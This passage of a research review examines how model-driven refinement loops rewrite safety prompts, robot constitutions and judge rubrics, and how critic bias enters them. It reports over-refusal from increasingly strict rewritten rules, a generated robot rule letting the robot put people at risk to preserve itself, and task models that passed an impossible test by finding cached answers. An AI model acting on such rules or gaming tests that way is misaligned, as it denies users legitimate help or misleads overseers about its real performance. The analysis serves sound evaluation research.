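| 1 | "discouraging illegal or unethical activities" |
| 2 | "unequivocally discouraging illegal or unethical activities" |
| 5 | "unequivocally discourage any actions that violate laws or harm individuals or communities" |
| 10 | "unequivocally reject any actions that violate laws or pose risks to well-being" |

Gallego notes that the first rewrite made the biggest change. Later rewrites made the text stricter, and by the tenth, the principle covered anything that poses a risk to well-being, which is broad enough to include activities such as skiing if read literally.

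The request to GPT-4o-mini encourages this. It begins by stating that the previous critique and revision "were insufficient", although the study's safety classifier rated all of Hermes 3's revised answers as safe. It then asks for a principle that will make later critiques "more thorough and detailed". The request also asks for general principles and tells GPT-4o-mini to avoid details of the example, which makes a narrow rule less likely.

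The rewrites also show signs of phrasing habits. In three of the six runs that Gallego prints, the first rewrite begins "All ... must prioritize". But the request was for text that reads like a constitutional principle, so this phrasing may not be GPT-4o-mini's own preference.

In another run, the model's task was to act as though it had forgotten a particular concept. The first rewrite turned this into a principle about protecting people's privacy, and the fifth version mentioned "mental health issues", presumably because of one of the examples. The average rating for this task was still slightly higher with rewriting than with a fixed self-critique (4.76 against 4.62 out of 5), so the rating did not reflect the change in the principle's topic.

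The method made weak models much safer. With Mistral-7B, the share of safe answers to 52 attacks rose from 35% with a fixed self-critique to 86% when GPT-4o-mini rewrote the principle for the first ten requests. This test contained no harmless requests, so we can't tell from Gallego's results whether the stricter wording increased over-refusal.

Gallego also had other models rewrite the principle. Mistral-7B scored 0.95 when GPT-4o rewrote it and 0.83 when o1-mini did, while Mixtral-8x7B scored 0.90 with GPT-4o and 0.95 with o1-mini. He compared only the scores, so it is unclear whether the rewriting models wrote different kinds of principle.

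### Amendments to robot constitutions

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, had a language model amend rules for robots up to ten times. For each rule, the model invented a situation in which the rule fails, then wrote an amendment to cover it. An amendment can loosen a rule as well as tighten it. For example, Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human, which would rule out life-saving surgery, so the amendment introduced the idea of minimizing harm.

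The table compares two constitutions. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged whether an action violated them, and accuracy is the share of its judgments that matched human ratings. In the adversarial test, the prompt also told the model to reverse its own sense of good and bad, so it had to rely mainly on the constitution.

| Amending passes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov's Three Laws: characters | 370 | 650 | 760 | 806 | 1,101 |
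| Accuracy, normal | 85.1% | 83.0% | 83.0% | 83.3% | 81.5% |
| Accuracy, adversarial | 65.1% | 56.5% | 60.9% | 53.4% | 54.0% |
| 32 generated rules: characters | 2,990 | 5,813 | 9,852 | 33,776 | 66,803 |
| Accuracy, normal | 79.1% | 84.4% | 83.8% | 86.7% | 85.7% |
| Accuracy, adversarial | 58.4% | 69.5% | 72.1% | 74.6% | 76.9% |

Amending made the Three Laws worse and the generated rules better, although the generated constitution became 22 times as long. Sermanet and colleagues observe that after ten passes the rules tend to be "quite general and verbose" and to resemble one another. Accuracy counts both kinds of error together, so it doesn't show whether the amended Three Laws forbade too much or too little.

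Some of the printed rules are too permissive, and others are too strict. A 24-rule constitution that had gone through two passes made safety a priority "unless a greater good for humanity or for my own existence can be achieved". An amendment probably added this exception, which could let a robot put people at risk to preserve itself. In a live demonstration with a generated constitution, the model objected to cutting a banana because it classified the fruit as a fragile item.

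*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025), a companion paper, asks a model to list possible ethical problems in each rule and then amend the rule to address them. This wording implies that every rule has a fault. One rule began as "I shall not initiate violent actions against humans unless in immediate self-defense." By the fifth amendment, it ruled out self-defence "if it poses any risk of harm to a human". The paper presents this as closing a loophole, which is reasonable for a robot, but the amended rule could forbid even blocking a blow, since that may carry some risk. Two passes improved generated constitutions the most, by an average of 3.7 percentage points, though some constitutions got worse.

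### A loop that counted both errors

When a loop measures both unsafe behavior and over-refusal, its edits can loosen an instruction. In *Enmo Safety* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex attacked Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed the results and proposed changes to Haiku's safety prompt over seven rounds. With the starting prompt, Haiku refused 33.3% of harmless requests and behaved unsafely in 1.1% of cases, so over-refusal was the larger problem.

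The loop kept two new clauses, both aimed at over-refusal. The first was an instruction not to refuse requests outside the listed categories of harm merely on general legal or terms-of-service grounds. It reduced over-refusal to 26.7% and left unsafe behaviour unchanged. The second was an instruction to assume that the listed tools and accounts were available in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. Over-refusal stayed at 26.7%, and unsafe behaviour fell from 1.1% to zero. The test had 90 cases, so that drop is a single case and could easily be chance.

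The checks were stricter about unsafe behaviour than about refusals. One check rejected four proposed clauses before scoring because they contained "safety-weakening" phrases. This may have been prudent, but any clause that permits more requests is likely to contain such phrases, and nobody tested whether these four would have reduced over-refusal safely. The acceptance test also initially rejected the first successful clause, because a platform error had removed one case and the program treated 1 unsafe answer in 89 as worse than 1 in 90.

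Other recent designs give the rewriter ways to loosen a policy. *SafeEvolve* (2026) shows the rewriter successful recoveries as well as failures and warns it to "Avoid broad refusal", and the agents in *MAC* (2026) can remove rules from a constitution. But a warning doesn't identify which refusals were wrong, and being able to remove a rule helps only if the evidence includes the rule's downsides.

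*VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) provides that evidence by judging each policy edit on both the failures it fixes and the correct decisions it breaks. Some correct decisions allow an action, so an overly broad ban loses points even if the latest failures were all harmful actions. VEPA's policies are formal conditions that a program can check, so these losses are easier to detect than with a prose instruction. Nguyen and colleagues report better overall results than other guardrails on three benchmarks.

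### How strongly feedback can affect safety

These studies show how safety texts change and sometimes how the changes affect behaviour, but none tracks how a critic's bias enters the text over successive versions. A search for other studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that did. A study could do this by giving several critics the same transcripts, keeping the rest of the loop fixed and counting the rules of each kind that each critic's feedback added to the instructions.

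Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, found that the safety of optimized prompts was more sensitive to corrupted feedback than to corrupted inputs. This is evidence that feedback can strongly influence an instruction. But the corruption was deliberate, so the result doesn't provide an estimate of the effect of ordinary critic bias, which isn't designed to cause harm and may be much weaker.

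The same study used TextGrad to make GPT-4.1's answers more helpful, giving it only harmful requests and using genuine helpfulness scores as feedback. After the first batch, TextGrad rewrote the system prompt to put safety first. Harmful compliance was 7% at the start and never exceeded 5% over the next 50 steps. The models' own bias toward safety may have contributed. The score may have contributed too, because harmful compliance rose when the study used two other scores that rewarded harmlessness less. Zhao and colleagues didn't report over-refusal.

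### When extra caution is worth the cost

A cautious critic can be the right choice where a harmful answer costs far more than a wrong refusal. Its broad rules may also stop attacks that the testers haven't thought of. If an edit prevents $\Delta H$ harmful answers and adds $\Delta R$ wrong refusals, it is worthwhile when

$$\frac{C_h}{C_r} > \frac{\Delta R}{\Delta H}$$

where $C_h$ is the cost of a harmful answer and $C_r$ the cost of a wrong refusal.

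Suppose, for example, that a service receives 1,000 sensitive requests, of which 10 are harmful. Based on the GPT-5.2 figures above, the safety prompt would prevent about 2 harmful answers and add about 109 wrong refusals, so it would be worthwhile only if a harmful answer were more than about 52 times as bad as a wrong refusal. If 100 of the requests were harmful, the ratio would fall to about 5. Adversarial transcripts can't show how common harmful requests are in a real service, because nearly all of their requests are harmful.

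Even a ratio of 52 is easy to justify for a request that could help someone cause mass casualties, but it is less clearly justified for the pharmacy's assistant, because refusing to answer the parent could delay a child's treatment.

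## Detecting and limiting the critic's influence

An instruction may include "Explain your answer in detail" because the task needs it, because the critic tends to ask for it, or because the rewriter adds it unprompted. The finished text looks the same in all three cases. A developer can tell them apart by changing only the critic and seeing which rules in the instruction change.

### Swapping the critic

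Suppose a developer refines the message-sorting instruction with each of three critics, keeping the starting text, the labelled messages and the rewriter the same. Each critic gets 20 runs, using the same set of 20 random seeds, so all three see the same batches of messages in the same order. The developer then repeats the runs without data, so the critic reads only the instruction and suggests improvements. This shows what advice it gives before seeing any errors.

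People who don't know which critic was used then read the 120 finished instructions and count the rules of each kind, using a list drawn up beforehand. A language model could count more cheaply, but it might overlook the same things as the critics. The table shows how many instructions out of 20 contain each rule. These results are invented.

| Rule | A | B | C | A, no data | B, no data | C, no data |
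|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-check your answer | 17 | 16 | 18 | 16 | 17 | 17 |
| Explain your answer in detail | 15 | 5 | 4 | 14 | 4 | 5 |
| Treat deadlines within 24 hours as urgent | 14 | 15 | 13 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ignore text that the customer forwarded | 2 | 13 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rule about detailed explanations depends on the critic and hardly on the data, so it reflects critic A's preference. The deadline rule appears with every critic, but only when the critic sees messages, so it comes from the evidence. Critic A seems to overlook forwarded text.

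The advice to double-check appears with all three critics. Either they all tend to give this advice or the rewriter adds it on its own, and swapping critics can't show which. Another 20 runs in which the rewriter receives no criticism could help distinguish these explanations. If the advice still appeared in about 17 of them, the rewriter alone would be enough to explain it.

Runs with the same critic also differ, so a gap between critics has to be larger than chance would produce. If two critics each lead to a rule with probability $p$ in each of $n$ runs, their counts typically differ by about

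$$\sqrt{2np(1-p)}$$

With 20 runs and $p = 0.5$, that is about 3. Counts of 12 against 8 would be weak evidence, because a gap at least that large arises by chance about a third of the time. For 15 against 5, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives p = 0.0038. Comparing three pairs of critics on four rules makes 12 comparisons, which lowers the usual threshold of 0.05 to about 0.0042, so this gap barely passes. With five runs per critic, even 5 against 0 would fail (p = 0.008).

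Published results suggest that several seeds are necessary. In *DLPO*, Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran TextGrad three times to refine an instruction for multilingual maths problems. Accuracy averaged 61.8%, with a standard deviation of 17.6 points.

The developer should also count the rules after the first round, when every critic has read the same outputs. In later rounds, each critic comments on a different instruction and therefore on different errors. Running the loop both without and with an acceptance test shows what each critic contributes and what survives the test.

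Xu and colleagues come fairly close to this design in their work on STEVE, but they changed the critic and rewriter together and reported only scores. With TextGrad, accuracy on questions about following directions reached 88.2% with GPT-4o in both roles, 78.6% with GPT-5 and 66.9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. These results can't show how much the choice of critic matters, because the scores for the starting instruction also differ between the three sets of runs, although the same task model was following the same text and no critic was involved yet. On questions about a table of penguins, the starting scores were 80.8%, 66.2% and 63.5%, so something other than the critic moved the scores by as much as 17 points.

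### Tracing and removing sentences

A developer who has only one finished instruction can still look for the source of each sentence if the program kept a record. After every edit, the program would store each new or changed sentence with the round, the criticism and the cases behind that criticism. In the message-sorting example, the sentence about deadlines would link to the message about the flight. "Double-check your answer" would link to the same criticism, even though nothing in the message or the error calls for it.

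The record matters because identically worded rules can have different origins. In Wahi's example, a numerical limit on contract terms may come from a published standard, or a model may have inferred it because three failing cases happened to exceed it. Only the limit from the standard is likely to hold for new contracts. Wahi tests a rule by asking whether it would still be correct if someone replaced every case in the evaluation set.

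Even without a record, it is possible to tell where some sentences in an instruction came from. *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (Davari, Garg and colleagues, 2025) includes a refined instruction for judging what caused an event. It contains the words "Instruct the model to weigh the influence of various factors", which are advice to whoever writes the instruction, but the task model receives them as part of its own instructions. The text also asks for clear criteria, and later for specific ones, but never gives any. Another instruction in the paper, for comparing biomedical sentences in general, tells the task model to consider miRNA and nucleotide-binding pockets, which almost certainly come from particular training examples.

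A record shows which criticism came before a sentence, but the rewriter might have added the sentence anyway. To check, the developer can delete one remark from the criticism and repeat the rewriting call, say, 20 times. If a sentence such as "Double-check your answer" appears as often as it did with the remark included, the remark wasn't the cause.

Removing sentences from the finished instruction answers a different question, namely whether they affect the task model. For sentence $s$ in instruction $P$, the effect on performance $J$ is

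$$\Delta_s = J(P) - J(P \text{ without } s)$$

The instructions should be tested with and without the sentence on the same questions, because then only the questions where the results differ matter to the comparison. Suppose that, out of 200 questions, eight are answered correctly only with the sentence and two only without it. The sentence appears to add 3 percentage points to accuracy, but a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time if the sentence had no effect. Testing every sentence this way takes many questions, and most of the effects will be too small to detect.

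If an instruction contains three requests for the task model to verify its answer, removing any one of them may change nothing. Removing all sentences of one kind together, or all those that trace back to one critic, is better.

A removal test also can't expose a bias that raises the score. Removing the false rule about definitive answers, for example, would lower accuracy. To detect such a bias, the developer needs a measure that the loop has never used to choose edits. In Web of Lies, this could be accuracy on the puzzles whose answer is "unknown". For the message-sorting instruction, it could be the share of outputs that a program can read, or ratings from people who haven't seen the judge's rubric. Once the loop starts using such a measure to choose edits, the developer needs a new one.

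### What the critic receives and may answer

The most direct remedy is to give the critic facts it can't easily replace with general advice, such as correct answers, failed tests or compiler errors. The experiments with compiler errors and false labels suggest that this helps most when the critic couldn't have worked out the facts itself. But using labels this way also passes on their errors, as when Wahi's loop deleted the tax rules.

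When a problem has no label, the critic could solve it before seeing the task model's answer, which could reduce the anchoring that Zhou describes in judges. Nobody has tested whether solving first improves written criticism, and it can't help with problems the critic can't solve.

The critic's prompt should also allow it to report no fault, and ideally to report that a label looks wrong. None of the experiments described here tested the effect of this permission alone. A developer could measure it by showing the critic outputs that people have verified as correct, then counting complaints with and without the permission. Xu and colleagues' method, STEVE, builds a similar safeguard into the procedure around the critic. It requests criticism only of wrong answers and stops editing when the current instruction fails on too few training examples to fill a batch of four.

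Another option is to filter criticism before it reaches the rewriter. *TextReg* (2026) describes a method that suppresses feedback likely to produce narrow or redundant rules, then checks the rewritten instruction for the same problems. If a language model judges redundancy, however, it may let its own stock phrases through.

### Repeated samples from one critic

One of Davari and colleagues' two remedies, Monte Carlo Signal Aggregation, collects several independent criticisms of the same errors from the critic. A language model then summarises them, keeping advice that recurs and dropping outliers. The other remedy, textual regularization, adds a second kind of feedback that identifies what to preserve in the instruction. Davari and colleagues added both to PromptAgent, an existing method that refines instructions by criticising errors and searching among the resulting versions. The table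 shows test accuracy in per cent with GPT-3.5-turbo, averaged over five runs.

| Task | PromptAgent | With repeated samples | With feedback from successes | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal judgment | 58.6 | 60.8 | 63.6 | 64.4 |
| Naming geometric shapes | 52.1 | 57.8 | 61.6 | 63.3 |
| Questions about penguins | 65.1 | 66.1 | 66.9 | 68.6 |
| Similarity of biomedical sentences | 62.5 | 67.0 | 68.2 | 70.4 |
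| Whether one sentence implies another | 81.7 | 84.2 | 84.2 | 85.7 |

Repeated sampling raised average accuracy by about 3 points and reduced the standard deviation across runs on every task, from about 4.2 points to 2.6 on average. The test sets had only 40 to 200 questions, and the gain on the penguin questions wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.083). Accuracy rose up to about six samples and then declined. Davari and colleagues attribute the decline to summaries becoming generic when they have to cover too much, which also happens when loops pool criticisms of different cases.

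Sampling several criticisms reduces random error but may strengthen the critic's bias. Suppose the critic advises double-checking in 70% of its samples and mentions forwarded text in 30%. If the summary keeps only advice that appears in at least four of six samples, it includes the double-checking advice 74% of the time and the remark about forwarded text 7% of the time. The stock advice goes from just over twice as common in single criticisms to more than ten times as common in the summaries. The actual summariser doesn't count votes this strictly, but it is told to favour consistent advice, and a critic's phrasing habits are very consistent across samples. One way to limit this effect is to keep an unusual remark when the critic can point to the case that supports it.

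### Several critics with similar errors

Critics with different biases could correct one another, and in some loops adding them would increase token use very little. In a run that Wahi measured, diagnosis, rewriting and review used about 15,000 tokens, while testing the instruction on 100 cases used about 45 million, so two more critics would hardly have changed the total.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Agreement was substantially higher among accurate models and among models with the same developer or base architecture. So a stronger critic may give better advice, but its remaining mistakes may be more like those of other strong models.

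Choosing models from different companies may not help much either. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the errors of ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21, and they were about as correlated between providers as within them. This seems to conflict with the 2025 result about shared developers, but the two papers used different tasks and measures, so both may be right.

A correlation of 0.21 sounds low, but it limits what a panel can add. If every pair of judges has the same error correlation $\rho$, then averaging $N$ of them reduces error by as much as averaging

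$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Ten judges with $\rho = 0.21$ are worth about 3.5 independent ones, and no number of judges would be worth more than 4.8. This formula is a simplification, since the correlation varies from pair to pair.

Even this may be too optimistic for critics. Correlation measures whether errors vary together from case to case, so if every critic recommends double-checking in every case, that shared request adds nothing to the correlation. Averaging critics reduces the random part $e_i$, but the constant $b$ shrinks only if the critics' biases point in different directions.

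*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds of judge made correlated errors, even though one wasn't a language model prompted in the usual way. The correlation persisted when each vendor's more capable model did the judging. The data couldn't separate the possible causes, which include shared training, overly literal reading, a reluctance to give top grades and disagreement among the human raters. Some of what looks like shared bias may therefore be error in the human labels used as the reference.

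All three papers studied answers or verdicts, and nobody has measured the corresponding correlation for written criticism. The critic-swap experiment would measure it. In the invented table, adding critic B to critic A would help with forwarded text, where their counts differ, but not with double-checking.

When a panel of judges decides which examples to trust, a program can also discount agreement among judges who tend to make the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* proposes CorrFilter, which ranks an example lower if its support comes from such judges. But no fixed rule worked best under every pattern of shared errors, and the program first has to estimate those patterns.

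### Limits on the rewriter

Peng and colleagues limit how many sentences the rewriter may add, delete or change in each round. They combine this limit with what they call textual dropout, which randomly selects some existing sentences to stay unchanged for that round. With ten sentences and a dropout rate of 0.3, three stay fixed and the rewriter may edit the other seven.

With both limits, accuracy rose more steadily on maths and counting problems, but the experiment doesn't show what each contributed. Peng and colleagues omit dropout from their final recommended combination.

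In the earlier model of rules that enter and leave an instruction, slower editing only delays the effect of critic bias. Suppose a limit halves both the chance of adding the stock advice, from 0.15 to 0.075, and the chance of removing it, from 0.03 to 0.015. After ten rounds, the advice is in 51% of instructions instead of 72%, but the long-run share is still 83%. The recommended schedule allows larger edits at the start and smaller ones later. If much of a critic's bias arrives in the first rewrite, the schedule restricts edits least when that bias enters.

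Limiting length is more promising because it makes removal more likely. Peng and colleagues asked the rewriter to simplify sentences and delete irrelevant ones. Averaged over six seeds, accuracy rose from 93.3% to 94.0% on grade-school maths, from 55.0% to 55.9% on harder maths with longer calculations, from 67.9% to 70.5% on competition maths and from 81.0% to 87.2% on counting. The gain on counting may be largely due to chance, because the standard deviations in their similar experiments on that task were mostly between 9 and 14 points. Another limitation is that the rewriter has to classify the advice it tends to give as irrelevant before deleting it.

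Local editing restricts where a change can go. *Local Prompt Optimization* (Jain and Chowdhary, 2025) asks the model to mark the words that need changing, with at most five words per mark, and then to edit only those. GPT-4o did the editing and GPT-3.5-turbo did the tasks. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.5% on two maths datasets and 2.3% on a broader set of reasoning tasks. It also rose by 6% on an internal instruction of about 8,000 tokens, where the limit lets a developer update the rules for one tool without exposing the rest to rewriting.

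However, the advice added at the marked places can be as generic as before. In one example, the starting instruction was "Let's think step by step", and the marks covered nearly all of it. Local editing added advice to read carefully and verify each calculation, while unrestricted editing at least mentioned rounding rules. Jain and Chowdhary also report that local editing sometimes overfitted, with scores close to 99% on the development data. Their method only instructs the rewriter to stay within the marks, but a program could enforce this by rejecting any change elsewhere.

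### Learning what to keep from correct answers

The other remedy Davari and colleagues tested was feedback from successes. A model reads correct answers, attributes them to particular parts of the instruction and recommends keeping or strengthening those parts. By itself, this raised average accuracy by about 5 points, as the table above shows.

Xu and colleagues obtained poor results with criticism of correct answers, but their critic had to suggest improvements to something that worked, whereas this model has to identify what should stay.

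The protection also helped when an instruction moved to a new model. An instruction refined for GPT-3.5-turbo scored 95.8% on the penguin questions when GPT-4o followed it. Refining it further using only errors lowered the score to 92.3%, and adding feedback from successes raised it to 96.7%. The test had only 79 questions, so each difference amounts to a few questions.

The weak point is attribution, because a model that reads a correct answer can't observe which sentence of the instruction produced it. The model may credit advice that it would have given itself. "Double-check your answer" could get credit whenever an instruction containing it succeeds, even if it didn't help. If protection lowered the chance of removing that sentence from 0.03 to 0.01 per round, the long-run share of instructions containing it would rise from 83% to 94%.

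In the runs with GPT-3.5-turbo, protection worked best when it began after three or four rounds, because starting earlier preserved weak wording. By then, the critic's stock advice may already be in the text. Combining this feedback with removal tests would be safer, because a sentence would then be protected only if it had a measured effect.

### Testing against cases that already worked

STEVE's acceptance test, called regularized verification, guards against edits that fix difficult cases by damaging easy ones. The program keeps a pool of training examples that the starting instruction answered correctly. In each round, it tests three candidates on four current failures and on 20 examples from the pool. With $I$ for the improvement on the failures and $R$ for the loss on the pool, a candidate's score is

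$$I - \lambda_t \max(0, R), \qquad \lambda_t = 1.5 + 0.1t$$

where $t$ is the round, starting from 0. The best candidate replaces the current instruction only if its score is above zero.

In the earlier example of a ban on "unknown", the original instruction answered 58 of 100 puzzles correctly. The ban fixed 15 of the 42 failures but broke 8 of the 58 successes, so $I$ is 0.357 and $R$ is 0.138. In the first round, the score is 0.15 and the ban passes. By the twelfth round, $\lambda_t$ has risen to 2.6, so the score is just below zero and the ban fails, although it would still raise total accuracy. The test can therefore reject a false rule that selecting on ordinary accuracy would keep, but only late in the run.

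A penalty of 1.5 can also be too lenient. If the current instruction gets 76% right, an edit that breaks a given share of the successes loses about three times as many answers as it would gain by fixing the same share of the failures. Some edits will therefore pass even though they lower total accuracy. STEVE limits the damage by choosing the final version on separate validation data.

Four failures is also a very small sample. Suppose any change of wording has a 10% chance of turning a given failure into a success. Then a useless edit has a 34% chance of fixing at least one of the four, and with three useless candidates, the chance that at least one does so is 72%. Such an edit passes unless it also breaks enough easy cases.

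Removing this test lowered accuracy from 86.2% to 84.1% on maths, from 93.2% to 91.5% on general knowledge and from 95.7% to 92.2% on counting. The effect is plausible but small for test sets of 100 questions. Xu and colleagues also compared the whole method, STEVE, with TextGrad using newer models, with GPT-5.4-mini doing the tasks. STEVE scored 52% against 44% on a harder counting test and 44% against 34% on geometric shapes, but led by only 0.1 points on maths and 0.5 on code. Testing the candidates adds 72 answers per round.

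Held-out cases show whether an improvement extends beyond the training examples. Wahi splits his cases once, never shows the held-out ones to the models and records only their pass rate. In his largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. He considers this his only defensible evidence of generalization, but the held-out gain amounts to just two cases. Held-out data also can't correct for a judge's bias, because the same judge grades both sets.

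### Six attempts to repair the judge

If the judge is biased, developers can try rewriting its rubric. Wahi did this for a judge that rated code too generously on a scale of 1 to 5. He compared its ratings with reference ratings for 54 software directories.

| Round | Change | Exact matches | Matches out of 54 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting rubric | 46.3% | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions | 44.4% | 24 | 0.69 |
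| 3 | Maximum scores for code with backend memory leaks | 46.3% | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 44.4% | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum scores for unclosed subscriptions in user interfaces | 42.6% | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Rationale before the score | 51.9% | 28 | 0.57 |

None of the four changes to the rubric improved on the original 46.3%. The last change kept the rubric but moved the rationale before the score. A language model writes one token at a time, so a judge that gives the score first may write a rationale to justify it. When the rationale comes first, the score can depend on the reasoning.

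Wahi concludes that structural constraints work better than written advice. The result supports trying the new order, which takes almost no effort, but the gain over the original rubric was only three matches, with one run per round. He didn't test the original rubric with the rationale first, and the rules added in earlier rounds were still in place. Those rules may have started to work once the judge reasoned before scoring.

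Another weakness is that a model supplied most of the reference ratings, so part of the improvement may be closer agreement between the judge and that model.

A similar order might help a critic. The critic could quote the faulty passage, state what the correct answer required, explain the difference, and only then recommend an edit. This hasn't been tested on instructions.

### Separating diagnosis, writing and approval

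Wahi's system also divides the work so that no model can both propose and apply an edit. One model diagnoses the failures but may not suggest wording, a restriction meant to prevent it from inventing a diagnosis to justify a preconceived edit. A second model writes the edit, a third reviews it, and a coordinating program runs the tests and applies the change. The models start each round with no memory of earlier rounds.

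Before the review, the program checks the number of edits, the number of examples, the output format and any added instructions to use tools. The program rejects any edit that fails one of these checks, and the reviewer can't overrule the rejection.

Over about fifty rounds, Wahi logged 13 rejections and reversals.

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the reviewer had approved the edit | 6 |
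| The edit told the task model to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The edit added too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder replaced the rubric | 1 |
| The task model passed an impossible case | 1 |

Task models passed all 47 cases in a suite, including one whose reference answer no honest analysis would produce. That impossible case revealed that the models had found cached answers. Without access to files, models given the same instruction passed 68.1% of the cases. Wahi now recommends adding impossible cases deliberately, so that a perfect score triggers an audit.

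None of the 13 events involved a critic's preference or phrasing habit. "Double-check your answer" is a single short edit that uses no tools and leaves the format intact, so it would pass every mechanical check. The reviewer might flag it as unnecessary, but the reviewer is from the same model family as the critic and may share its biases. The acceptance test wouldn't stop the edit either, because it accepts edits that tie with the current version. Separate roles make a bad edit easier to trace and reverse, but they don't give the models different biases, and Wahi didn't compare his system with one in which a single model did everything.

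He leaves several failures unresolved. There is no mechanical remedy for a judge that ranks a typo above an illegal contract term or rejects a correct explanation for its wording. The scan for tool instructions recognises only the phrases it was written to find. The models' shared guidelines allowed four edits and three examples per round, but the program allowed only two edits and one example, so an edit could follow the guidelines and still be rejected.

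Wahi proposes dividing the judge's work into four roles. One model gathers facts, a second argues for a higher score, a third argues for a lower one, and a fourth decides. Verified defects would automatically cap the score, so a serious memory leak would limit it however persuasive the argument for a higher one. He hasn't tested the design, and he warns that the debate might produce a well-argued transcript but the same lenient verdict.
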